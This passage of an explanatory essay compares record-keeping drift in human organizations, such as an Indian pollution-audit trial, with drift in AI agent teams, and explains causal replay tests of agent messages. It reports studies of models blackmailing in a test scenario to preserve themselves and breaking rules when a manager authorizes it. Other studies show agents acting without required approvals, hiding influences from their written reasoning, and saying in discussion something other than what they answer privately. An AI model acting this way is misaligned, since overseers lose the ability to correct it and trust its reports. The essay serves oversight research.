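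The board, the auditors and the factories all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable, even though the scheme had strong formal safeguards. The board certified the audit teams, limited each to 15 factories a year, and could strike off any auditor who filed false reports. No audit firm could keep the same client for more than three years in a row. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while doing the work properly at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, which means many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported. The board considered the reports useless and hardly reviewed them.

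Working with the board, the researchers changed the rules for a random half of 473 factories during 2009 and 2010. The other half continued as before. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, so a factory could neither pick a lenient auditor nor dismiss a strict one.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
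- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings, typically within two weeks. Auditors knew how likely a re-check was, but the visits were unannounced.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

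Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of factories under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare reported with actual pollution in both groups.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93 percent of factories met the limit for airborne particles, but 59 percent of the re-checks were over it. The reported readings also clustered in a narrow band just below the limit, while the true readings from the re-checks were widely scattered. That scatter ruled out two honest explanations for the clustering, namely that factories cleaned up just enough to pass or that the regulator had set the limit at a level most could narrowly meet.

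Some of the true readings were also much lower than the auditors had reported. Auditors seem to have written down a figure just under the limit by default, even for clean factories, because documenting a very low reading requires proper sampling. The records therefore hid good performance as well as bad.

| Result near the end of the second year | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
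| Particle readings just below the limit, according to re-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |
| Average understatement of pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | about 0.09 |

For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of organic pollution in water, the 0.3 standard deviations in the last row is about 60 milligrams per litre. The legal limit was 30 milligrams per litre.

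The new rules therefore removed about four-fifths of the false reports of compliance, though a cluster below the limit remained. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and the same firm reported more violations where the new rules applied. This is good evidence that the false reports came from the terms on which auditors worked rather than from a shortage of honest or competent auditors.

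It is much less certain which of the four changes mattered most, because every factory in the treatment group received all four. The timing suggests that the accuracy payments may have been important. Reported pollution under the new rules rose sharply just when those payments began, by about a quarter of a standard deviation relative to the other group. But the researchers did not randomize when the payments started, so something else could have changed at the same time.

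They also argue that each part depended on the others. If nobody re-checked their work, auditors could have taken a higher fee without measuring anything. Re-checks alone would have left them dependent on clients who wanted leniency. An auditor whom the factory could not dismiss would still have cut corners if the fee did not cover the sampling. This reasoning is plausible, but the trial can't confirm it.

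### When an honest record changes the work

The new rules reduced pollution as well as making audits more truthful. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution themselves in both groups and found it 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at the factories under the new rules. Almost all of the reduction was in water pollution. The size of this effect depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories under the old rules, and it falls to 0.11 standard deviations if the most extreme readings are capped. The researchers had reason to think those readings were genuine, since the same factories had long records of violations.

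The improvement came from the worst polluters. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The board's penalties help explain this. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the board threatened to close the factory or cut off its electricity in over 70 percent of cases. It did so in under 10 percent of cases when pollution was less than one and a half times the limit. Correcting the record therefore changed what factories did only where the board was likely to act on the results.

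In each year of the trial, about three in ten factories filed no audit, and the new rules did not significantly change that. The trial lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that re-checkers might eventually collude with auditors. They estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and brought $7,300 in benefits, but called these figures far from definitive. Even so, the trial is unusually strong evidence because it measured how a single change in incentives affected both the record and the work itself.

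### Closing the gap from the other side

In Gujarat, the record changed first and some of the practice followed. A gap can also close when an organization starts doing what it had only announced, which sociologists call recoupling.

Disclosure alone sometimes seems to be enough to narrow the gap. Until 2004, American companies did not have to disclose whether they were carrying out the share buybacks they had announced. The stock market regulator then required them to report their purchases every quarter, so investors who saw an announcement could also see the purchases. *The Effect of Enhanced Disclosure on Open Market Stock Repurchases* (2007) followed 365 programmes announced that year and found that companies had become more likely to complete their buybacks. The comparison over time had no control group, so rising profits or a change in share prices might explain some of the increase.

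Recoupling can also start inside an organization, without an inspector forcing it. In *From Ritual to Reality* (2010), András Tilcsik studied a government agency in a post-communist country that had adopted a formal budgeting procedure to satisfy outsiders. Its officials, many of them from the old regime, went on dividing the money at their own discretion. To maintain the appearance of compliance, the agency hired younger staff with the right training, and these newcomers believed in the procedure. As they gained numbers and influence, the procedure began to determine the budgets, and the older officials lost the discretion that the appearance of compliance had protected. Because the change depended on who joined and left the agency, it would be difficult to predict or to bring about on purpose.

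*The Myth Incarnate* (Hallett, 2010) describes a more painful case in an American city school. The school had accepted the official language of accountability, but its teachers still ran their classrooms largely as they saw fit. A new principal took accountability literally and began to watch lessons and enforce standards closely. Teachers no longer knew what was expected of them, a condition Hallett called epistemic distress. They came to remember the years before the principal arrived as orderly, and they organized against the changes. The gap between policy and practice narrowed, but the school lost the trust and settled routines that had let it function.

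Some gaps between record and practice may be easier to close by requiring less. Berdahl and colleagues recommend that insurers stop rewarding long notes, which would bring the notes into line with what doctors do without making them examine every patient's ears. Wong and Gerras similarly want army headquarters to issue fewer requirements, and leaders to accept an honest report of 85 percent compliance in some areas. Neither study tested its proposal. In both settings, though, making people do everything they now record would be a poor remedy, because doctors need that time for patients and the officers don't have it.

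## Which of these causes apply to AI agents?

In human organizations, records drift from practice partly because of rewards, copied habits and the way people divide up checking, and AI agents have versions of all three. Records also drift because people want approval or fear blame, but those causes don't apply to the manager agent at the payments company, which has no career to protect or profession to answer to.

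*The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (Liu, 2026) calls groups of agents a "partial organizational analogue". Like firms, they divide work into roles, combine partial results and fall into routines. But prompts, memory, tools and permissions maintain those routines, while a firm relies on trust, identity and moral responsibility. A human reviewer may read code carefully because missing a fault would be embarrassing, but a reviewer agent does so only if its instructions and training lead it to. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (Xian, Gabison and colleagues, 2025) compares firms and agent systems feature by feature. Contracts and the balance of risk and reward set incentives in a firm, while a reward function sets them in an agent system. The reward function is therefore the first place to look for a counterpart to outside approval.

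### Grading that reads the text

The organizations Meyer and Rowan described kept up formal structures because outsiders rewarded them for it. Agents face similar pressure when a grader reads what they write. Suppose the payments company trains its agents partly on how highly engineers rate the final reports. Whatever raises the rating becomes more common, including confident claims about tests that never ran. This can happen even if the agent doesn't want approval. The same selection can happen without training if the company tries ten prompts and keeps the one whose reports its engineers like best.

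Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, argues that an agent rewarded for approval checks its work against what it expects its supervisor to accept, and so "has learned the supervisor, not the task". When agents supervise other agents, the errors compound from one layer to the next. The paper's own cases are only illustrations, but it cites experiments in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. If raters respond the same way, rating agents on their explanations rewards them for being persuasive.

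The same mechanism applies to agents, but with a different reader. Garfinkel's clinicians wrote for a court or supervisor who might one day open the file. A trained agent may write in whatever way satisfied its grader during training, even when no grader is present.

Agents also respond to authority when they have nothing to gain from it. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) tested whether models would follow a rule under various fines. When the prompt included a manager's blanket authorization, compliance fell to zero in 15 of 48 combinations of model and enforcement level. When it included a board policy that put cost before compliance, five models' compliance fell to between 0 and 4 percent, however large the fine. The experiment shows that an agent can face the conflict that starts decoupling in human organizations, between a written rule and a superior's wishes. It measured conduct,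 not records, so it doesn't show that any records became false.

### Cheap text and lossy notes

The effort of recording should matter less for AI agents. An agent can write a paragraph in seconds, and the action log takes it no effort. Reading takes more work because every later agent has to process the messages that earlier ones left in the shared history.

*What Should Agents Say?* (Huang, Wu and Zhang, 2026) compared five ways of passing work between agents. Forwarding everything, including the sender's reasoning, took a lot of computation and rarely gave the best results. The paper then introduces a protocol that keeps the action taken, the evidence for it and the result, but removes the reasoning before the message enters the shared history. The protocol cut the text that the models processed by an average of 38.7 percent, with equal or better performance. That gives builders a strong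 reason to adopt it, but auditors would lose the part of the message most likely to explain why an agent acted, unless the software stores it elsewhere.

Short notes can also omit facts that the next agent needs. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) tested six models in settings where the researchers knew what an agent should pass on. All six lost knowledge when a successor received the agent's own short account instead of its experience. A note written by an agent that could read the full record recovered most of the loss. So a handover note can be a poor guide to the work even when its writer isn't hiding anything, and keeping the underlying log makes it possible to write a better one.

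### Habits that outlast their authors

The helicopter crews Snook studied drifted from procedure over three years. Drift could also develop across AI agents, even though many run for an hour and remember nothing afterwards, because what one agent writes can remain for the next to read.

In June 2026, thousands of agents undergoing timed tests on OpenAI's infrastructure used a small public wiki to share questions and answers. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) studied the agents' choice of words in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*. An agent typically stayed active for about two hours, but its pages usually remained for days. Newcomers adopted a wording roughly in proportion to its share of the text already on the page. For example, some wrote "R4" for the fourth round of a test and others wrote "#4", depending on what they found there. When the page and recent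 edits elsewhere favoured different wordings, newcomers followed the page 72 percent of the time. Each page therefore developed its own conventions without anyone setting them. Because these conventions concerned wording rather than checking, they show how practice could drift but don't show that agents broke a rule.

Stored text can also carry behaviour from one agent to another. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026), researchers gave an agent another agent's memory and conversation history but left its assigned personality unchanged, and it then acted and narrated much like the other agent. They report only two such swaps, but both had this result. If the payments company replaces its reviewer agent and gives the new one the old files, the new reviewer may keep the old one's shortcuts.

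A written rule may also remain in place when agents don't fully follow it. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RELIC*, gave new teams of coding agents the rules that earlier teams had developed. The new teams passed 25.4 percent of test cases with no inherited rules, 34.6 percent with the rules as readable text, and 41.2 percent when software also applied the same rules to the work. Some of that last improvement may have come because the software applied rules that agents had read but not followed. But the software also set priorities and assigned responsibilities, so the improvement doesn't measure how often agents failed to follow the rules.

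People who talk often also develop shorthand that outsiders find hard to follow. Models don't do this by default. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) had pairs describe abstract figures to each other over 50 rounds. Human pairs cut their descriptions from 20 words to 6, while pairs of GPT-5 copies went only from 58 to 56, even as their accuracy rose from 56 to 99 percent. This is probably because models have no incentive to be brief. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to be both understood and brief, and its messages shrank by up to 41 percent over a game. Training for success alone made them 7 percent longer. In a second experiment by Jones and colleagues, instructing the model to be brief and to shorten its descriptions over time was enough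 to produce shorter descriptions. Whether agents develop shorthand therefore depends on whether builders train or instruct them to be brief, and the cost of rereading messages gives builders a reason to.

### Narrow tasks and similar reviewers

Each of Snook's radar controllers had reason to think the other was responsible for the helicopters. Narrow assignments can have the same effect among agents. At the payments company, the worker, the reviewer and the manager can each report truthfully on their own part even though nobody has asked any of them whether the release is safe for customers.

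A second reviewer may add less in an organization of AI agents than in a human team. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, reviewer agents usually come from the same model family as the agent whose work they check. They may therefore miss the same faults, so two approvals can be much less independent than they look.

The reviewer also needs some power over the result. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (2026) argues that adding a reviewer settles little until the designer decides when the reviewer's recommendation can override the original decision. If the manager will release the software whatever the reviewer recommends, careful and careless reviews lead to the same result, so training on results gives the reviewer no reason to be careful.

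### Where the comparison breaks down

Agents' records have some advantages over human ones. Agents have no colleagues to shield, and they exchange as stored text much of what office workers would say informally in person. Developers can also log entire runs and replay them with one thing changed, which is much easier than sending engineers back to factories, as the researchers in Gujarat had to do.

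*Artificial Organisations* (2026) gives a related reason for optimism, arguing that divided duties and regular audits can make a group reliable even when its members are not. It reports 474 completed projects, all small writing or curation tasks. Software can strictly enforce the division of duties, for example by withholding the worker's explanation until the reviewer has judged the code.

Other differences between agents and people make agents' records less reliable. Professional norms sometimes lead people to speak up against their own interests, as the Thiokol engineers did before the *Challenger* launch. *Institutional AI* (2026) holds that designers can't rely on agents to have internalized such values and should build outside incentives that make compliance the best choice. But those incentives depend on what the overseer can observe. If the overseer sees mostly the agents' own text,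 the incentives will reward text that looks compliant, and that kind of reward causes decoupling.

Scale makes this worse. A clerk may learn over a career which phrases satisfy an auditor, but developers can train a model on millions of episodes, and every copy of the model starts with whatever it learned.

The writer and the reader may also be copies of one model, which helps them understand each other but doesn't help the overseer. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, two copies of a model reached 99 percent accuracy, while pairs of a human and the model reached about 70 percent, even though both kinds of pair wrote ordinary English.

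### The argument from necessary communication

The best reason to expect agents' records to stay accurate is that agents need them to make good decisions. Suppose a good decision depends on facts held by different agents, who can share them only through messages. If the team keeps deciding well, its messages must contain those facts. If the messages are in plain language, an overseer can also read them, and training for good results will penalize false ones. Many human records lack this protection, since the clinic could treat its patients well with half-empty files.

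A similar argument applies to a single model. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes tasks that require a model to reason in writing from tasks where it tends to do so but doesn't need to. When the model needs to reason in writing, the text is part of the computation, so a monitor has a chance of catching dangerous plans that require long reasoning.

*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) shows that agents sometimes have to exchange facts to reliably get the right answer. One agent knows which of two connector types a customer ordered, and another knows which type arrived. If both types are equally likely and each agent reports only its estimate of the probability that they match, both always report 50 percent. These reports are honest but don't help determine whether the connectors match. In a larger version of the task, combining such estimates gave 44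 correct answers out of 60, while passing on the specifications gave 60 out of 60.

Older experiments with small neural networks show the same pressure during training. In *Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages* (Kharitonov, Chaabouni and colleagues, 2019), a sender network saw an eight-bit number and a receiver network saw some of its bits. The receiver had to output the whole number, so if it already had *k* bits, it needed 8 − *k* more. After training, the messages carried close to that amount of information. When the receiver had all eight bits, the messages still carried some information, but shuffling them did not change its answers.

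The argument has gaps even for facts. Agents often share files as well as messages, and copies of one model can coordinate without either because they give the same answer far more often than two people do (*More than Independent*, 2026). An agent may also receive a fact and fail to use it. When Chu and Shen sent a model a complete table of 1,024 entries in compressed form, it looked up the right entry in 22 of 25 cases, and in all 25 when it had more room to reason.

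### Facts the receiver needs, and reasons it doesn't

A more serious limit is that the receiver usually needs to know about the task, not the sender. The manager has to learn whether the tests passed, but can act just as easily on an approval that hides the deadline's influence, and the release may still go well. Necessary communication therefore protects the facts that the receiver link depends on, but it doesn't protect the sender link when the stated reason makes no difference to the result. If the manager gave less weight to approvals made under time pressure, necessary communication would protect the reason too, because the team would make worse decisions whenever the reviewer hid the pressure.

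Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) tested the single-model version directly in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*. They gave models difficult medical diagnoses and kept only cases in which a model reached the answer less than 1 percent of the time without written reasoning. They compared how often the model gave the correct diagnosis with and without a detail such as the patient's sex. If a model is right 50 percent of the time with the detail and 40 percent without it, the detail must have mattered in at least a fifth of its correct answers, since (50 − 40) / 50 = 0.2. By this measure, sex influenced at least 19 percent of correct answers and one clinical attribute at least 24 percent, but the models almost never acknowledged this influence in their written reasoning.

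This is possible because a model can need written reasoning for one part of a problem and not for another. It might have to convert laboratory values step by step, then base its diagnosis partly on the patient's sex without mentioning it. Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to work better when the behaviour of concern takes many consecutive steps. If they are right, an elaborate plan to deceive the engineer would be hard to carry out without writing it down, but a preference for Friday releases would leave no trace. Their tests covered four fairly small open models on harmless tasks, but one clear failure is enough to refute the claim that the reasoning a model needs to write out always reveals what influenced its answer.

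Pressure for efficiency can widen the gap. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) points out that training for a task need not preserve distinctions that only a monitor cares about, and that rewarding short reasoning can remove them. It also reports that training can make reasoning more useful to monitors, so the loss isn't inevitable. But someone has to train for that specifically, because rewarding task performance alone won't produce it.

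### Four predictions

Taken together, these arguments predict different outcomes for different parts of the audit trail:

- Text drifts where someone grades it, or where the agent believes that someone does. Stated reasons should drift further than claims that a log can check. The prediction fails if rewarding explanations leaves them just as faithful as before.
- Text that a receiver must act on stays accurate about the task. A team that kept making good decisions while its messages misstated the facts would count against this, unless the facts were reaching the receiver some other way.
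- Approvals that cannot change the outcome become formalities. Reviewers without the power to stop a release should find fewer faults than equally capable reviewers who have it, while their approvals look just as thorough.
- Frequent messages shrink into local shorthand, provided that training, instructions or costs favour brevity. If messages stay long and clear to outsiders under sustained pressure to be short, the prediction is wrong.

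## How can one test whether a message reflects the cause of a decision?

The four predictions depend on distinguishing text that shapes decisions from text that accompanies them, and the two can look identical in an audit trail. Researchers tell them apart by changing a message, or something that may have influenced its writer, and rerunning the decision. They must test the sender link and the receiver link separately, because either can hold without the other.

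If the manager at the payments company ignores an honest objection from the reviewer, only the sender link holds. If the manager releases the software because of an approval that hides the deadline's influence, only the receiver link holds.

*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) draws a similar distinction for small neural networks that learn to send each other signals. Positive signaling means an agent's messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. Positive listening means the messages change how the other agent behaves. Positive signaling is a weaker condition than the sender link, because a message can show what an agent will do without showing why.

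### Messages that predict decisions without causing them

Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of networks on games in which each player's reward depended on both players' moves. The rewards changed every round, and the players could exchange symbols before moving. After training, a player's message gave information about its next move, but changing the message had almost no effect on the other player's move in 89 percent of the smallest test games and 99.9 percent of the largest.

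The researchers then trained new pairs and replaced every message with a random one before delivery, so neither player could learn anything from the other's messages. The original messages still predicted their senders' moves about as well as before. This happened because each player used the same internal layers to choose a move and to produce a message, so the message carried information about the move. When the researchers gave each player separate networks for the two tasks, the messages largely stopped predicting the moves.

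Among language-model agents, a message can match a decision without influencing it when the two share a cause. Suppose tests pass for 70 of 100 proposed releases. The reviewer approves those 70 and objects to the rest, while the manager looks only at the tests, releases the same 70, and delays the others. An auditor reading the trail would naturally conclude that the reviewer controls releases, although the manager never considered the reviews.

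Causal inference has a notation for this difference. P(release | message = approval) is the probability of a release when the reviewer happened to approve. P(release | do(message = approval)) is the probability of a release when an experimenter shows the manager an approval, whatever the reviewer wrote. The "do" marks an intervention, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) describes as setting a value in a way that overrides its usual causes and leaves the rest of the system alone. A drug trial does this when a coin toss decides who takes the drug, so that education and health insurance no longer influence who takes it.

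The receiver effect of sending message *m* instead of message *m′* is then:

P(decision | do(message = *m*)) − P(decision | do(message = *m′*))

In the example, the manager releases the software after 100 percent of approvals and 0 percent of objections, a difference of 100 percentage points. But it would release the same 70 of the 100 versions whether an experimenter showed it an approval every time or an objection every time, so the receiver effect is zero.

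To measure the effect in a real system, researchers save the state of a run just before the receiver reads the message. They restore that state in a test environment, where no real release can go out, and let the receiver decide after reading one version of the message. Then they restore it again and repeat the test with the other version. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that any claim that an agent acted because of something in its history should be backed by this kind of evidence. Someone who only reads the finished transcript can't distinguish a cause from something that happened alongside it.

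### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented too. An auditor collects 200 cases in which the worker knew about a Friday deadline and recommended a release, which the reviewer then approved or rejected. To test the receiver link, the auditor replays the reviewer's decision with three versions of the worker's message.

| What the reviewer reads | Approvals in 200 cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
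| The original recommendation to release | 160 | 80% |
| No message | 156 | 78% |
| The same message with the verdict reversed | 152 | 76% |

The receiver effect is 80 − 78 = 2 percentage points compared with no message, and 80 − 76 = 4 points compared with the reversed one. If the reviewer writes that it approved on the worker's recommendation, that reason is idle in most cases. This may not be a problem, since a reviewer that reads the code carefully should approve good releases whatever the worker recommends. But a reviewer that approves almost everything would produce similar figures. The auditor could distinguish the two kinds of reviewer by planting faults in the code and checking whether approvals fall.

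To test the sender link, the auditor removes the deadline from the worker's instructions and replays the worker's part. In 60 of the 200 cases, the worker now recommends holding the release, so the deadline changed the recommendation in those cases. The original message mentions the deadline in only 12 of the 60, or one in five. The auditor divides by 60 rather than 200 because the deadline changed nothing in the other 140 cases, and a message that cited it there would have given a reason that had no effect on the recommendation.

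This calculation assumes that the worker would repeat its recommendation if nothing changed, so the auditor should also replay the 200 cases with the deadline left in. If 10 recommendations change anyway, chance could account for about 10 of the 60.

Different sets of changes could produce the drop from 160 approvals to 152. Eight approvals may have become rejections while nothing else changed. If the message had no effect, all eight changes would go in the same direction less than 1 percent of the time. Or 30 approvals may have become rejections while 22 rejections became approvals. An imbalance at least that large would arise by chance about a third of the time, but the average would hide any real effects among those 52 changes that went in opposite directions.

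### When a wrong message overrides a right answer

Such cancelling effects occur in practice. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied pairs of agents in which one drafts an answer and the other reviews the draft and gives the final answer. They tested five models as reviewers on five benchmarks, covering database queries, reading comprehension and questions that require combining several facts. They hid the draft, showed it, or reversed its conclusion, while keeping the reviewer's own evidence, such as the relevant passages, fixed.

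Showing receivers the draft led them to answer wrongly on 297 (11 percent) of the 2,667 questions they could answer correctly from their evidence alone. The rate varied widely and reached 32 percent in one of the 25 combinations of receiver and benchmark. Most of these errors came from drafts that were wrong. In 77 of the 82 harmful changes examined (94 percent), the receiver had adopted the draft's specific wrong answer. Chance would produce about 20 percent if each question had only five plausible wrong answers.

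The reversals are more direct evidence that the conclusion in the message was responsible. In all 11 combinations tested, accuracy fell when the researchers replaced a correct conclusion with a wrong one and rose when they did the opposite. In a stricter test, they changed only the final answer and one sentence stating the conclusion. This had a statistically significant effect in four of nine combinations, which suggests that the supporting argument also matters.

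The results gave less support to other explanations. On the database task, GPT-4o mini went from right to wrong 17 times with the message and only twice with an equal number of attempts without it, so a second attempt alone is unlikely to explain most of these errors. Describing the draft as unverified output from a tool made no detectable difference, which is evidence against the idea that receivers were deferring to a teammate. Having the receiver commit to an answer before reading the draft didn't help either.

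These receivers sometimes followed wrong messages even when they had what they needed to answer correctly, although in decision theory extra information can't hurt someone who is free to ignore it. But among receivers with their own evidence, the messages changed accuracy by an average of only −0.6 percentage points, with a margin of error that included zero, because they corrected about as many answers as they spoiled. An auditor who looked only at overall accuracy might have concluded that the receivers ignored the messages.

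The receivers' written reasoning was also misleading. Two annotators read 60 traces in which a receiver had abandoned a right answer, and they almost always agreed that the receiver had cited the relevant evidence and then followed the draft anyway. An overseer could mistake such a trace for an independent check.

Gong and colleagues used questions with definite answers and gave the receivers ideal evidence. GPT-4o mini, an older and fairly weak model, wrote most of the drafts. Stronger models wrote fewer wrong drafts and so spoiled fewer answers, but receivers still copied the errors that remained. The experiments don't show how often receivers copy errors in open-ended work.

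In *SwarmSafe-Delta*, Zhu (2026) applied the same approach to actions. A coordinator agent recommended a step, and an executor agent could check the requirements before acting, act immediately or do nothing. When acting immediately would break the rules, for example because a required approval was missing, executors did it anyway 21.4 percent of the time after reading the real message, 5.0 percent after a neutral message in the same format, and 1.0 percent with no message. The neutral message is an important control because receiving any message made executors more likely to act, and Zhu would otherwise have attributed that part of the effect to the recommendation.

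A follow-up separated the messages by what they recommended. When the coordinator recommended acting immediately, executors broke the rules in 218 of 219 cases, compared with 21 when a neutral text replaced the recommendation. When it recommended checking first, they broke the rules in none of 713 cases, compared with 39 with the neutral text. In this setting, the recommendation usually determined the action. However, the tasks were artificial, and the executor made a single choice from three options, which probably gave the recommendation more influence than it would have in a long project.

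### Testing messages that nobody can read

The receiver test doesn't require anyone to understand the message. In latent communication, agents pass each other internal numerical states in place of words, so an overseer can't read what they exchange. But researchers can still swap one message for another and observe what the receiver does. Zhang and Emu did this in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (July 2026), using two sizes of the open model Qwen3. They compared the sender's real message with no message, with a message the sender had produced for a different problem, and with one the receiver had produced itself. Their audit separates four quantities:

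- Encoded information is what someone can work out about the sender from the message, in this case whether the sender's own answer was right.
- Sensitivity is how far the receiver's predictions change when researchers remove the message or swap it for one about another problem.
- The value of specific content is the gain in accuracy from a message about the current problem over a message about another one.
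- The value of a separate agent is the gain in accuracy from the sender's message over one that the receiver produces itself with a similar amount of computation.

The first corresponds to positive signaling and the second to positive listening, while the last two show whether listening helped. The overall effect of adding a message is the effect of a message about another problem plus the value of the specific content. On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, the smaller model's accuracy fell by only 1.00 percentage point overall, because receiving any message of this kind lowered it by 6.17 points and the relevant content recovered 5.17.

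| Model and problem set | Overall effect | Message about another problem | Specific content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |

On the competition mathematics of MATH-500, the smaller model gained 15 points, and more than half of that gain remained when the message concerned a different problem. For the larger model, about four-fifths of the gain remained. Those portions can't have come from anything the sender had worked out about the problem at hand, so a higher score alone is not clear evidence that the agents were sharing useful information.

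On GSM8K, the smaller model did no better with the sender's message than with one it had produced itself, so the useful content didn't require a second agent. On MATH-500, the larger model did 10 points better with the sender's message, with an uncertainty range of 2.5 to 20 points. Each comparison used between 40 and 100 problems, so the method is more convincing than any single figure.

An overseer can use this kind of audit to establish that a message mattered, but not to learn what it meant. A latent message also contains no stated reason to compare with the real cause. For the sender link, an auditor can therefore test only whether the numbers in the message encode some fact that the researchers chose in advance.

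### Finding what a message leaves out

Testing the sender link on ordinary text is harder because the researcher has to guess what may have influenced the sender. One method is to plant a cue, like the deadline in the worked example, but this can miss influences on agents that collect their own information. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) found that all 15 models tested were less likely to disclose following a cue when it arrived through a tool than when it was in the user's message.

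Another method is to ask the agent the same question privately. Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Believed but Not Said*, had groups of ten agents discuss a factual question for 16 rounds. Three agents in each group were planted and kept asserting the same false answer. After each round, the researchers asked each of the other seven for its own answer in a separate call that the group could not see. These agents gave the false answer privately in 51.6 percent of turns but endorsed it in the discussion in only 19.7 percent. In one discussion about where a painter was born, an agent privately gave the planted answer, Orchies, both before and after it spoke, but in the discussion it only wondered why so many of the others had come across Amsterdam.

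Someone monitoring the discussion would therefore have greatly underestimated how far the false answer had spread. The private answer is also text from the same model, and the wording of the question can affect it. Comparing it with the agent's public messages shows that an agent can tell the group one thing and answer differently in private, but not which of the two would guide its next action.

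Researchers can test whether a stated reason affected a decision by removing it and checking whether the decision changes. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, did this with written reasoning from a test scenario in which models resort to blackmail. Removing statements that the model's own survival came first had very little effect on whether it chose blackmail, while removing sentences that planned the threat had more. An overseer who accepted the stated motive would probably have misunderstood the decision.

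### Unnatural edits and overlapping causes

Editing a message to test whether it affects a decision can make an influential message seem irrelevant if the edit looks out of place. Macar and colleagues tried to discourage blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed, for example, doubt or ethical concerns. Sentences that they wrote themselves or copied from other transcripts had effects close to zero. The effects were much larger when they let the model continue from the same point many times and chose a continuation with the intended meaning. Some of these insertions eliminated the blackmail entirely.

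A test can also overstate a message's influence. Lowe and colleagues warn that deleting a message can change a network's output simply because the network has never processed an empty channel, even if the message contained nothing useful. Careful studies therefore compare several replacements. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), for example, replays each decision with seven versions of the message, including an unrelated text, no text, and one agent's words under the other's name.

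Even perfect edits can miss causes that overlap. Suppose the manager releases the software if the tests pass or the reviewer approves, and both happen. Removing either the test results or the approval doesn't change the decision, because the other is enough. Tested one at a time, each has an effect of zero, although the manager would not have released the software without at least one of them.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) addresses this with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit. The method starts with none of the causes present, adds them one at a time in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the outcome. When either of two causes is enough to produce the release, the first one added produces it and the second changes nothing. Each comes first in one of the two orders, so each receives half the credit. The number of replays grows quickly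 with the number of messages. Ten messages can be present or absent in 1,024 combinations, and each combination needs several replays, so researchers usually estimate the values from a sample of orders.

Written reasoning has its own form of overlap, since a model can restate a deleted idea a few sentences later. Macar and colleagues dealt with this by regenerating the text until the idea stayed out. Before this correction, all types of sentence seemed about equally important.

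### Chance, and decisions that are rare

Replays also vary when nobody changes anything. Zhu repeated 192 decisions without changing the prompts, and the action changed in 14 of them (7.3 percent). This variation is especially misleading when researchers study only decisions that went wrong, because some of those would have gone right on a second attempt. In Zhu's follow-up, hiding the message prevented 209 of 218 violations but led to 31 violations in cases that had previously gone well, a net reduction of 178.

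A saved state can be incomplete without anyone noticing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. Copies restored from the same state always matched each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when failures were infrequent and in 20 when they were more common. The saved files left out the position in the sequence of random numbers, and restoring it removed every difference. Researchers should therefore check that replays match the original run, not just each other.

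Even a well-run test on a sample reveals little about rare decisions. If an auditor tests 200 cases and finds no hidden cause, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5 percent, based on a common rule of thumb that divides 3 by the number of cases to get a 95 percent upper limit. A company that makes 10,000 such decisions a year could have 150 with a hidden cause. This limit also assumes the sample resembles the decisions the auditor cares about, but a release during a security emergency may follow a different pattern from 200 routine ones.

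For an unusual decision, the auditor can replay the decision itself many times, if the system saved its state. Suppose the manager releases the software in 90 of 100 replays with the reviewer's approval and in 60 of 100 without it. The approval raised the probability of a release by 30 points, but this doesn't show whether the actual release depended on it. At least 30 of the 90 releases must have depended on the approval, since only 60 happen without it. At most 40 can have, since the manager withholds the release in only 40 replays without the approval. The probability that the actual release depended on the approval is therefore between 33 and 44 percent. More replays would make those two limits more precise but wouldn't close the gap between them.

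## How does training change what a model writes about its reasons?

Most researchers who test the sender link plant a cue for a single model. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2025 by putting hints in multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 percent of the time.

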